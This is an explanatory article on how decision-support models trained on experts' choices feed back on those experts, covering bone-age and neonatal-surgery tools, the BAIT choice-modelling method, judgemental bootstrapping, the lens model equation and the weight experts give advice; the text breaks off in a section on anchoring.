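# How Decision-Support Models Trained on Expert Judgement Change the Experts Who Use Them

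## What is a model trained on experts' choices, and how does it feed back on them?

A decision-support model is a computer program that takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer for a person to consider before deciding. Hospitals use these programs to read scans, and child-protection agencies use them to sort incoming reports. Many are built with machine learning. Developers gather past cases, attach an answer, called a label, to each one, and adjust the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. What the program learns therefore depends heavily on where the labels came from.

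An expert-trained model learns to reproduce experts' judgements, which serve as its labels. Bone age assessment is one of the clearest examples in medicine. A doctor treating a growth disorder wants to know how mature a child's skeleton is for the child's age, so a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with an atlas of reference images and picks the closest match. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) followed managers in an American radiology department for eleven months as they tried out five AI tools, including one for bone age. It notes that the task has "no absolute measure of performance". Hospitals use different atlases, radiologists disagree with one another, and one radiologist can read the same X-ray differently on different days. The labels therefore usually come from radiologists, and the model is scored on how closely it matches them.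 In *Enhancing Pediatric Bone Age Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence*, the mean error of 8.54 months is the model's average distance from ages that radiologists had determined. Its distance from the true bone age is unknown, and it isn't obvious what the true bone age would be.

An outcome-trained model learns from labels that record something other than an expert's opinion. The survey *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network trained on knee X-rays from 2,877 people who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The main label was the patient's own score for pain in that knee. The X-rays also came with radiologists' assessments of how bad the joint looked, so another team could have used the same images to build an expert-trained model, though it would have had noisy labels. The usual severity scale for knees, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade,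 runs from 0 to 4, and *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning* cites reliability figures (kappa) for it of only 0.56 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Why organisations train on judgements

An organisation may train a model on experts' opinions rather than on facts because the facts are often too expensive to establish. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a healthcare company that wants a model to predict diagnoses from patient visits. Establishing a patient's true condition can take several specialists and a lot of time, so the company trains the model on all its doctors' diagnoses, including the wrong ones, which are already on file and cost nothing extra. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*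 (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about organisations generally, and adds that their records usually contain only one expert's decision per case, because having several experts assess each case requires costly review panels.

Some outcomes are never recorded. For example, a test result exists only if a physician ordered the test. If physicians always skip the test for a certain kind of patient, no amount of data will show what the test would have found.

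Other outcomes are recorded but don't measure what the expert is judging. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied American child-abuse hotlines, where a call worker decides whether to send someone to visit the family. The models in use there predict whether the child will end up in foster care. But call workers must judge whether the child is at risk, and a family may need help even when the child doesn't need to be removed. The researchers instead trained on the call workers' decisions where those seemed consistent, and on foster-care placements elsewhere. This improved precision on cases where the call workers had recognised a risk that the placement data didn't capture. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes the experts' consistency doesn't come from a shared bias, which the data alone cannot rule out.

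When a decision depends on values, there may be no later outcome that shows whether it was correct. Doctors and parents face such a decision when part of a premature baby's bowel is dying and they have to choose between surgery and comfort care. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* evaluates a decision aid for this choice that its developers trained on expert knowledge. The aid outputs the percentage of experts who would advise operating. The evaluation compared that output with what doctors had done for forty patients, and reports an accuracy of 85% for a version built on experts from the same hospital and 80% for a nationwide version. "Accuracy" here means agreement with doctors, and without an outcome to check against, it could hardly mean anything else. The same is true of the model that Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) fitted to Dutch intensive-care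 doctors' choices about withdrawing life support in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*.

### The loop

Once an expert-trained model goes into use among the kind of people who supplied its labels, a loop becomes possible. It has four links.

1. Experts decide cases, and the organisation keeps their decisions.
2. Developers fit a model to those decisions.
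3. The model's output reaches the experts while they are deciding new cases.
4. The experts' new decisions, some of which the output has changed, become labels for the next version of the model.

Fitting the model again on newer data is retraining. In the healthcare company that Sühr and colleagues imagine, retraining might make doctors and model better together with each round, or worse. The company cannot tell which, because it also grades the model by how well it matches the doctors' diagnoses. An error that doctors and model share counts as a success. (The theory of where such a sequence comes to rest is a subject in itself.)

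Models trained on outcomes also create feedback, but they do so by changing the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews research on this effect and gives two hospital examples. In one, a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, the hospital arranges extra care after discharge, and the patient stays well, so the prediction turns out wrong. In the other, a model forecasts death, the doctors withdraw treatment, and the patient dies, which makes the forecast look right.

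When the labels are expert judgements, a model's prediction can change the label without changing the condition it describes. If a radiologist sees the model's bone age and revises her own reading by six months, the record changes but the child's bones do not, although the revised reading may later lead to different treatment. Sühr and colleagues build this into their framework, in which the true diagnosis stays fixed while the label changes. This makes the feedback harder to notice, because developers use the same labels to check whether the model is any good.

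It is less clear how often organisations close the loop in practice. The five radiology tools that Lebovitz and colleagues followed could not learn while in use. American regulation at the time required developers to submit a "frozen" model for approval and to seek approval again for any later change. A loop can still form under such rules, but experts' choices can change the model only when developers release a new version. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), by contrast, proposes closing the loop deliberately. Whenever a clinician overrides a recommendation, the system would treat the override as evidence of what good clinicians prefer and adjust later recommendations to fit. One proposed measure of progress is a falling override rate, tracked separately for clinicians of high and low estimated capability. This measure is ambiguous because overrides become rarer both when recommendations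 improve and when clinicians stop objecting.

### Two channels of feedback

The model can affect its own future labels in two ways. It can change the expert's own judgement, and it can fill the data with answers the expert would not have given alone. These effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

An unassisted judgement is what an expert decides without seeing the model's output on that case, and an assisted judgement is what the expert decides after seeing it. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) recorded both for doctors diagnosing eye disease with a retinal-image model that, as its title indicates, was developed from clinical practice. When the model's top prediction differed from their first diagnosis, trainees changed that diagnosis 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. At these rates, if a clinic kept only the final diagnoses,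 as clinics normally would, the next training set would be missing about three quarters of the trainees' first diagnoses that differed from the model's, and more than two fifths of the experts'. This can happen even if no doctor's way of reading a retina changes, because a doctor who still believes her first diagnosis but accepts the output to save time leaves the same label as one who was persuaded.

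The data channel can operate even without an expert in the loop. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained language models on clinicians' notes and reports, then trained each later generation only on the previous one's output. In a run that started with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample. No clinician made a decision in that cycle, so the whole effect came through the data. The models wrote documents rather than advising anyone, and the setup was close to a worst case because every generation after the first was trained without any human writing. Mixing real records back in, together with filtering for quality, preserved much of the diversity.

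The best illustration of experts changing without the model being retrained comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that runs in the background of a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal at points such as diagnosis and prescription. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before going on. The tool used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model working from written instructions and Kenyan guidelines, so it was not expert-trained in the sense used here, and nobody refitted it to the clinicians' choices. The clinicians still changed, as the share of visits in which the tool's initial output was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study among those who had it.

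The paper, which has several authors from OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4o, interprets this as clinicians learning to avoid red signals before they appeared. That seems the natural interpretation. It is harder to say how much of the change was better medicine, because a missing vital sign in the record was enough to trigger a red signal, and some of the learning may have been about filling in forms. The distinction hardly matters to the question of feedback, because in either case clinicians changed what they did before seeing the model's output, after the introduction of a model that was not retrained.

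Training only on cases where experts worked alone would block the data channel, but it might not keep the model's influence out of the training set. If months of advice have changed how the experts judge, their unassisted judgements also reflect that influence.

### Bias, convergence and drift

None of this is bad in itself, since an expert who takes good advice has become a better expert. Automation bias is narrower than taking advice. It is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take the lack of an alert to mean nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis that the scan contradicts, or miss a fracture because no alert appeared. In the retinal study, 70.4% of all changes of mind corrected a mistake, and only the 6.3% that replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong one could be cases of automation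 bias.

Convergence means growing agreement between experts and the model, or among experts, whatever its cause and whether or not it improves their judgement. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Bone Age Assessment to Improve the Accuracy and Consistency* reports an example. Junior, mid-level and senior specialists assessed bone age for 316 children with and without AI assistance. With it, their readings agreed more closely and were also closer to a reference, the mean reading of four expert specialists. The result looks like improvement because the readings were closer to that reference. Closer agreement alone would have been little evidence of improvement, since people who look at the same number tend to agree whether or not it is right.

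A reference can do that only if it is an independent yardstick, a standard of correctness that neither the model nor judgements it influenced helped to set. Four specialists reading the films without the tool would qualify, provided that earlier use of such tools had not shaped their reading. Independence is also a matter of degree. In the Nairobi study, outside physicians who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But those physicians worked from the clinical notes, which the tool had been prompting clinicians to improve. Patients' answers in follow-up calls were less open to the tool's influence. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

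Drift is a change in experts' judgement that a model causes and that brings it no closer to an independent yardstick or to what the experts would endorse on reflection. It could have happened in the American radiology department. When its managers tested the bone-age tool against readings by two of their own senior radiologists, the tool did worse than its published scores, and one manager wondered whether its developers had used different standards. If the hospital had installed the tool anyway, its radiologists might slowly have adopted the developers' standards. The disagreement would have disappeared without anyone learning which standard served the children better. The definition includes reflection because some choices, such as the one between surgery and comfort care, may have no independent yardstick. The remaining test is whether the doctors, after thinking it over, would stand by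 the way they now decide.

### Evidence in pieces

Very few researchers have observed the whole feedback loop. Sühr and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first theoretical treatment of models that learn from decisions influenced by earlier versions of those models. In their experiment, 1,408 participants worked on a packing puzzle with a known best answer. This allowed the researchers to measure the quality of each answer exactly, but the task did not involve professional expertise.

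Studies with real experts tend to end once the experts have responded to the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 critical-care physicians made treatment decisions on six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Advice from an AI system made no significant difference to the quality of their decisions, but there were signs that it affected those decisions indirectly, through the way physicians worked it into their own reasoning. The study leaves open what a model fitted to the physicians' answers would look like, and whether the physicians would have decided differently the following month without the system.

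The case for the whole loop therefore has to combine studies that show an effect of advice with studies that show an effect of retraining, and these usually involve different tasks, kinds of label and people. An effect on trainees reading retinal images may not be the same size in senior radiologists, and the collapse seen in language models trained only on their own output may not occur in a hospital where doctors still write half the notes.

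## How are experts' choices turned into a model, and why can it outperform them?

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) is a method for building models from experts' choices about invented cases. Councyl, a company that started at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, develops it. Both the decision aid for surgery on premature babies and the model of Dutch doctors' choices about life support are BAIT models. According to TU Delft's *Smart software assistant knows what your colleagues would do*, Councyl adapts the software to each customer, such as a hospital, mortgage lender or benefits agency, and the advice can be more or less binding.

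The mathematics comes from economics, where researchers have long inferred what people value from what they choose. If commuters choose often enough between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one, at varying prices and speeds, researchers can work out what an hour is worth to them. BAIT treats experts' decisions the same way. *BAIT* (Ten Broeke, Hulscher et al., 2021), the paper that introduced the method, argues that people find it very hard to explain their decisions, especially moral ones. Experts' choices may therefore be a better guide to their expertise than any rules they could write down.

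Invented cases also get around a shortage of data. The hospital in Groningen that worked on the premature-baby model sees only 10 to 20 babies a year for whom this decision arises. Intensive care has far more patients, but Thoral and colleagues point out that the available historical datasets lack the factors doctors use to decide whether to withdraw treatment.

### From twelve criteria to three percentages

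To start building the life-support model, six intensive-care specialists (intensivists) from two Amsterdam hospitals met several times with two choice-modelling specialists to agree on the criteria that influence the decision. The final list has twelve, including age, frailty before admission, the impairments the patient is likely to be left with, and whether the patient or family would find future disability acceptable. Each criterion has two to four levels. Age, for example, can be 40, 55, 70 or 85.

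Software then combined the levels into hypothetical patients, varying the criteria as independently as possible. In real records, older patients tend to be frailer, so it is hard to tell whether a doctor was responding to age or frailty. The researchers removed combinations that made no medical sense.

Each doctor judged 25 of these patients, choosing whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. Of the 75 doctors invited, 36 finished (26 intensivists and 10 fellows, who are doctors training in the specialty), giving 900 choices that serve as the labels. The patients were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes to include in the data.

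The next step was to fit a multinomial logit model, a standard formula for choices among several options. The model gives each option a score, V, by adding a constant to the sum of the criteria's levels, each multiplied by a weight. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^V(option) ÷ [e^V(continue) + e^V(trial) + e^V(withdraw)]

Here e is the number 2.718…, and withdrawal is the reference option, with its score fixed at 0. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the 900 observed choices most probable.

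Take a 70-year-old with a frailty score of 3–4 who had more than five years to live before this illness. The patient isn't improving and is suffering severely. The doctors expect mild heart failure (class II on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung impairment, and a neurological disability of 2–3 on the modified Rankin scale, which means slight to moderate. Everything else is at level 0, including the patient's values: future disability is "possibly acceptable". The published weights give these contributions:

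| Criterion | Level | Continue | Time-limited trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Age 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Prior life expectancy over 5 years | 2 | +0.974 | +0.682 |
| No improvement (rather than deterioration) | 1 | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Severe suffering | 1 | −1.140 | −0.391 |
| Heart failure, class II | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung impairment | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
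| Neurological disability 2–3 | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
| **Total score V** | | **0.705** | **0.988** |

Raising e to these scores gives 2.02 for continuing, 2.69 for the trial and 1 for withdrawal, whose score is 0. Dividing each by the total, 5.71, gives about 35% for continuing, 47% for a time-limited trial and 18% for withdrawal.

If the patient would most likely find future disability unacceptable, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 and the score for the trial by 1.94. The shares become about 5% for continuing, 26% for the trial and 68% for withdrawing. Age also has a large effect. If the original patient were 55 instead of 70, about 61% would continue and only 5% would withdraw.

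In the finished system, a doctor fills in the twelve criteria on a web page and sees these percentages, described as the share of colleagues who would make each decision. Colours show how strongly each criterion counted towards continuing or withdrawing.

The percentages are estimates rather than poll results, and it's possible that none of the 36 doctors ever judged a patient with this combination of levels. The model also uses one set of weights for everyone, so the display can't distinguish real disagreement between doctors from inconsistency in each doctor's choices. A figure of 47% could mean that about half the doctors would reliably choose a trial, or that each doctor would choose it about half the time, depending on the day.

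### How much of the doctors' judgement does it capture?

Thoral and colleagues report a good fit by a conventional measure, with a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25. That number is hard to interpret on its own, but their published log-likelihoods imply that the model gave the option the doctor chose an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. The model clearly accounts for some of the pattern in the doctors' choices but leaves a lot unexplained.

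The model misses some things because it is simplified. For example, it assumes that the difference between ages 40 and 55 matters as much as the difference between 70 and 85. When the researchers dropped this assumption, they found that age, prior life expectancy, and lung and kidney impairment had uneven effects across their ranges. They kept the simpler version because it is easier to interpret.

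The output also depends on who took part. The weights did not differ significantly between the two hospitals, but they did between intensivists and fellows, mainly because the fellows gave frailty more weight. The 70-year-old above has a 79% chance of getting a time-limited trial using the fellows' weights alone, and about 44% using the intensivists'. The fellows' figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten people. Still, the "47% of your colleagues" that a young doctor reads combines groups that weigh things differently.

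Experts' accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong, which is the main argument for studying their choices. In the planning sessions, intensivists suggested that the expected length of stay would affect their decisions, but it had no detectable effect in the experiment. Doctors may ignore such forecasts because they know them to be unreliable, or a length of stay may mean little without the diagnosis, which the cases left out.

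A model can influence its own training data before any hospital installs it, and that may have happened here. Before the final experiment, 23 doctors completed a pilot. The researchers discussed the resulting model in plenary sessions and used the feedback to revise the criteria and to replace narrative descriptions with structured forms. They then invited every eligible intensivist and fellow at the two hospitals to the final experiment. Some of the 36 who took part had probably seen a model of their own group's choices before they supplied the labels for the next one. Whether this changed anyone's answers is unknown, because the researchers did not compare doctors who had seen the pilot model with doctors who hadn't.

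### The neonatal studies

BAIT's longest run of studies concerns necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which part of a premature baby's bowel dies. Babies who need surgery will die without it, but up to half of those who have it die around the time of the operation, and many survivors have lasting disabilities.

For their pilot in Groningen, ten Broeke and colleagues had two surgeons and two neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) choose 14 factors. Fifteen experts from the hospital then each judged 35 invented cases. On average, the model's predicted share of experts recommending surgery differed from the actual share by 4.5 percentage points. That is close, but the researchers had used the same cases to fit the model. The result therefore shows that the model summarises the panel's judgements well, but is weaker evidence about babies the panel had not judged.

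Van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, extended the experiment to the whole country. They invited 109 specialists, and 62 completed the 35 scenarios. The most important factor was the outlook suggested by a brain ultrasound. Each step up, from poor to intermediate or from intermediate to good, multiplied the odds of recommending surgery by about four. Three of the fourteen factors had no significant effect: the baby's sex, its growth since birth, and the doctors' estimate of how well the parents would cope with future care.

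Surgeons recommended surgery in 62% of answers and neonatologists in 57%. Across the largest centres, the rate ranged from 53% to 63%. These differences are fairly small, and the researchers call the Dutch experts' values generally harmonious. But the model could still give a baby near the borderline a different percentage depending on whose choices it was trained on.

*Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* tested this on forty real babies, using one model built from the choices of 17 Groningen experts and another built from the choices of all 62. It reports 85% agreement for the local model and 80% for the national one. These figures depend on the cut-off above which the researchers counted a model's output as advice to operate. They set it where the model made errors equally often in both directions, which was 76% for the local model and 89% for the national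 one. They chose these cut-offs using the same forty babies on which they then measured agreement.

These cut-offs are very high. For the babies whose doctors had chosen comfort care, the national model's median estimate of the share of experts who would operate was 67.5%. With a cut-off of 50%, which is how most people would read "the majority of experts", the national model would have misclassified at least three quarters of these babies. The ranking of the babies was good, but the percentages can't be taken at face value as a guide to what doctors do.

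The researchers also balanced the sample artificially. Among eligible babies, 71 had surgery and 20 received comfort care, and they kept only the 20 most recent surgical cases. This design is reasonable, but it makes the task look different from the one doctors face. In the full group, a rule that always recommended surgery would have agreed with the doctors 78% of the time.

Finally, four senior clinicians from the same hospital filled in the model's inputs from old patient files, and they might have known or remembered what happened to each baby. The researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced the more subjective inputs, such as whether lung function was "good" or "intermediate", and they expect somewhat lower agreement in future cases.

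### Has BAIT changed anyone's judgement?

Ten Broeke and colleagues, who built BAIT, warned early on that in the worst case a misjudgement captured in the choice experiment could "carry over" into experts' real decisions. Their suggestions for reducing the risk include choosing the panel carefully and having experts answer in pairs, so that a surgeon and a neonatologist would have to discuss each case. They also present the output, a percentage of colleagues, as a description of what the panel would do rather than an instruction. Whether doctors treat it that way is an open question.

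The same paper recommends research on versions that update with each new real-life choice, and both later neonatal papers also anticipate such updating. The model would then learn from choices it may have influenced.

There is little evidence on how these models actually influence experts. *A new approach to artificial intelligence for decision support* (Ten Broeke, 2020) describes showing the Groningen results to many of the physicians who had taken part. The weights prompted discussion and led the physicians to reflect critically on their recommendations, but the study did not test whether those recommendations changed afterwards. For *The Human in Command*, Yildiz (2021) surveyed BAIT users at a consultancy and two hospitals about their autonomy. They felt relatively autonomous, but their ratings of autonomy's importance were higher than their ratings of how much the system allowed. A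 survey like this can't detect drift in users' judgement, because people can feel entirely free while their judgement changes.

*eXplainable AI in Personalized Mental Healthcare*, an undated white paper by the companies involved (Councyl, NiceDay and Deeploy), comes closest to a test. NiceDay is a Dutch online therapy platform whose therapists have 30 to 40 clients each and as little as half an hour a day to check on them between sessions. Councyl built models of how therapists chose which clients needed a closer look. Therapists judged real, anonymised cases without the models' recommendations and later judged the same cases with them, making 270 assisted judgements.

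The analysts assumed that a therapist's final probability of saying yes was a weighted average of the initial probability and the model's:

P(final) = λ × P(model) + (1 − λ) × P(initial), with λ = a + 2b × |P(model) − 0.5|

The formula comes from a master's thesis, Wijnands (2022), in *Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology*. λ is the weight a therapist gives the model's advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The term with b allows λ to rise as the model's output moves away from 50%. The estimates were a = 0.067 and b = 0.237, so λ would rise from about 0.07 when the output was 50% to about 0.30 when it was 0% or 100%. With a weight of 0.30, the model could change the decision of a doubtful therapist but not a confident one.

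Neither estimate was statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no influence to quite a lot. The therapists were new to the system and had already answered the same cases once, so some may have repeated their earlier answers. The white paper suggests that dependence could grow as therapists get used to the recommendations.

The companies then retrained the models, with the 270 assisted judgements making up about a third of the new data. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 70% to 68% for clients at the beginning of treatment, from 64% to 60% in the middle and from 72% to 73% at the end. But in the model for the beginning of treatment, four of the seven original criteria were no longer significant. The white paper attributes this to real clients varying less than invented ones, rather than to the model's influence on the therapists. On one criterion, how clients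 had filled in their diaries, 80% of the real cases had the same value, and a model can't learn how much a factor matters if it almost never varies.

None of the neonatal, intensive-care and therapy studies measured a lasting change in users. None had experts use the model for a period and then tested them on new cases without it.

### Why a copy can beat the original

It seems odd that a model could learn only from an expert and still be better than the expert. But consider a doctor who has a sensible way of weighing the facts and doesn't apply it perfectly. Some days she is tired, and some days she is thinking about the last patient who died. Her judgements are her usual policy plus a random deviation. When a developer fits a simple model to hundreds of them, the deviations largely cancel out and the policy remains. The model applies that policy the same way every time. Psychologists call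 this judgemental bootstrapping, after the idea of pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps. (It has nothing to do with the statistical resampling technique of the same name.)

Edward Bowman (1963) made the argument about managers in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*. He fitted equations to companies' past decisions about production and staffing, then estimated what it would have cost to follow the equations. The equations represented the managers' own average policy, and following them would often have cost less than the managers' decisions did. Bowman concluded that experienced managers tend to make roughly the right decisions on average, and that much of the cost comes from inconsistent decisions.

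Lewis Goldberg tested the idea on clinical psychologists in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine psychologists, some still in training, had used the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients to judge whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' recorded diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' judgements correlated with those diagnoses at 0.28, and the models' predictions at 0.31. The gain was small, and both correlations were low. The diagnoses used as the benchmark were also clinicians' judgements.

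Robyn Dawes (1971), in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions*, modelled the decisions of the committee of professors who selected graduate students for his psychology department. His model used test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's previous university. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the students, while the model's scores correlated at 0.25. He could check this only for admitted students, which makes such correlations look weaker than they would be among all applicants. Dawes also found that a cut-off on the model's score could have eliminated 55% of applicants without rejecting anyone the committee had accepted.

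The models' accuracy may owe less to the experts' skill than it appears to. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes returned to the data and compared the models of judges with linear models whose weights were random except for their signs, which were correct. On Goldberg's patients, the random models averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. On the admissions data, they averaged 0.39, well ahead of the model of the committee. Models that weighted every factor equally did better still in both cases.

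This undermines the idea that bootstrapping works by capturing the precise weights an expert gives each factor. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing which factors matter and in which direction, and adding them up consistently. For BAIT, this suggests that the planning sessions where experts choose the criteria may contribute as much to accuracy as the choice experiment does. The weights would still matter a great deal in a decision about values, such as one where people disagree about how much a patient's wishes should count relative to age.

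Later reviews found that the advantage is common but usually modest. Colin Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping should improve judgement slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2008) examined 249 task environments from 86 articles in their meta-analysis, *Determinants of Linear Judgment*. People's judgements correlated with the truth at about 0.56 on average, and replacing judges with linear models of themselves generally improved accuracy. Many of the tasks were done in laboratories by people who weren't experts, so we can't infer from the average how a senior surgeon would compare with a model of herself.

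### The lens model equation

Both reviews rely on an equation that shows when a model of an expert will outperform the expert. The equation is part of the lens model, which describes people as judging the world only through imperfect cues. Ledyard Tucker gave the equation its usual form in 1964.

Suppose we have many cases, and for each one we know the cues, the expert's judgement and the truth. We fit two linear models to the cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the expert's judgement, so the second is an expert-trained model. Then:

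r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the truth, or how good the expert is.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from these facts. (The e stands for environment.)
- Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the model of the expert. It measures how closely the expert sticks to a linear policy. (The s stands for subject.)
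- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the expert weighs the cues roughly as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert departs from her usual policy in the cases where the truth also departs from what the cues would predict.

The first term is what the expert achieves through her policy. The second is what she achieves by departing from it.

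The validity of the model of the expert, meaning the model's correlation with the truth, is G·Rₑ. Rₛ drops out because the model follows the policy perfectly, and the second term drops out because the model uses only the cues.

Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7 and Rₛ is 0.8. The model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The expert applies her policy imperfectly, so it contributes only 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.504 to her score. Her departures from the policy add about 0.43 × C, where 0.43 is the product of the two square roots. She scores about 0.55 if C is 0.1, which is less than the model's score, and about 0.72 if C is 0.5, which is more. They tie when C is about 0.29.

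Copying an expert's judgement helps when the model leaves out random errors, but it does harm when the model leaves out something the expert knows. If a doctor departs from the model in one case out of ten, the training data alone can't show whether she was distracted or had noticed something the model doesn't account for.

Bootstrapping can correct only an expert's inconsistency. If the expert gives some cue far too much weight, G falls, and the model copies the mistake. With G at 0.5 in the example above, the model would score only 0.35 however consistently it applied the policy. Constant errors also don't affect correlations. A radiologist who read every bone age six months too high would have the same r as one who read them all correctly, and the model's readings would also be six months too high. Pooling the choices of a panel doesn't remove an error that every expert on it shares.

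### Noise or knowledge at the bedside?

For the life-support and neonatal decisions, there is no agreed correct answer to put into the equation. The model's fit roughly shows how closely doctors follow a common policy, but G, Rₑ and C can't be calculated. Nobody can therefore say that these models outperform the doctors, and the papers don't claim that they do.

Goldberg's psychologists worked only from test scores, but Dawes's committee had whole application files and could notice things the model left out. In a BAIT experiment, the cases are invented, and the doctor knows nothing about the patient beyond the criteria on the form. Her choices can therefore differ from the model's only because of inconsistency, values that differ from her colleagues', or ways of combining the criteria that the linear model can't represent. This setting is good for removing noise, but it can't show how much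 relevant information the model will leave out in a real ward, where doctors know the diagnosis, have watched the patient for days and have talked to the family.

In the neonatal comparison, at least one model disagreed with the doctors about nine of the forty babies. One of the nine weighed under 500 grams at birth. The local model estimated that about 87% of experts would operate, and the national model estimated 94%. The parents wanted surgery, but the doctors decided against it. Their notes mention a severe infection that antibiotics weren't controlling and a lack of blood platelets that transfusions hadn't corrected. Neither was among the fourteen criteria. The closest criterion, the baby's medical course before the bowel disease, carried too little weight to reflect problems this severe. The doctors seem to have had relevant knowledge that the models lacked.

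Other cases are less clear. Three babies had surgery although both models put them below the cut-off for it, and all three sets of parents wanted the operation. Two of the babies died. The third survived and had normal cognitive development at the age of two. The researchers consider removing parents' preferences from the model because they might bias it, and note that three of the four babies who had surgery when at least one model had recommended against it died. Those deaths don't show that operating was wrong, because comfort care would have meant death for all four, and parents might reasonably accept a small chance of survival. The doctors may have been giving the family's wishes more weight than they had when choosing on a computer screen, rather than departing from good medical policy.

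If the hospital had followed the models in these nine cases, it might have corrected some inconsistent decisions, but in at least one case it would probably have ignored something the doctors knew.

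## How does a recommendation change an expert's judgement on the case at hand?

An expert-trained model can copy its experts' mistakes or leave out something they know. How much this matters for a patient depends on how far the doctor moves towards the model's output. Psychologists measure this with the weight on advice:

w = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a radiologist reads a child's bone age as 120 months, sees that the model's output is 130, and settles on 124. She has moved four of the ten months between her first reading and the model's output, so w is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 120 and 1 if she had adopted 130. The λ in the study of Dutch therapists is the same measure applied to probabilities.

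Giving the model a high weight can be justified. If the radiologist's errors and the model's are unrelated, and neither reads systematically high or low, the best weight on the model is the radiologist's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With typical errors of 10 months for her and 8 for the model, that is 10² ÷ (10² + 8²), or about 0.61. A radiologist who moved only 0.4 of the way to the model's estimate would be less accurate on average than one who moved 0.61 of the way.

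By coincidence, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, also found an average of 0.61 among lay people. They asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants, if released before trial, would be rearrested or miss their court date. Some workers saw the output of a model trained on what had happened to real defendants. Nobody gave both an initial and a final judgement, so the researchers compared the average predictions of workers who saw the output with those of workers who didn't. They left out 112 of the 500 defendants, on whom the model and the unassisted group nearly agreed, because near-agreement makes the measure unstable.

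Seeing the model's output improved the workers' predictions, but they still did worse than the model alone. Their opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its accuracy on the defendants they had seen. The weight they gave its score also varied with the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the unassisted group's prediction, the average weight was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. A careful appraisal of the model seems unlikely to produce that difference.

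There is usually no midpoint between two diagnoses, so researchers count how often people switch to the recommended one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw a model's recommendation. When it differed from their diagnosis, they accepted it 79.2% of the time. They were right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it, so they had little to gain from rejecting it more often. Professors accepted it less often than residents did, at 65.8%, but even they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

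### Starting from the number, or learning from it

Different processes can lead an expert to give a recommendation the same weight. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and don't adjust far enough away from it. A radiologist who sees "130 months" before looking at the X-ray might work downwards and stop at the first reading that seems acceptable. Another is rational updating, in which she treats the model's output as evidence and moves her estimate towards it as far as its reliability justifies.

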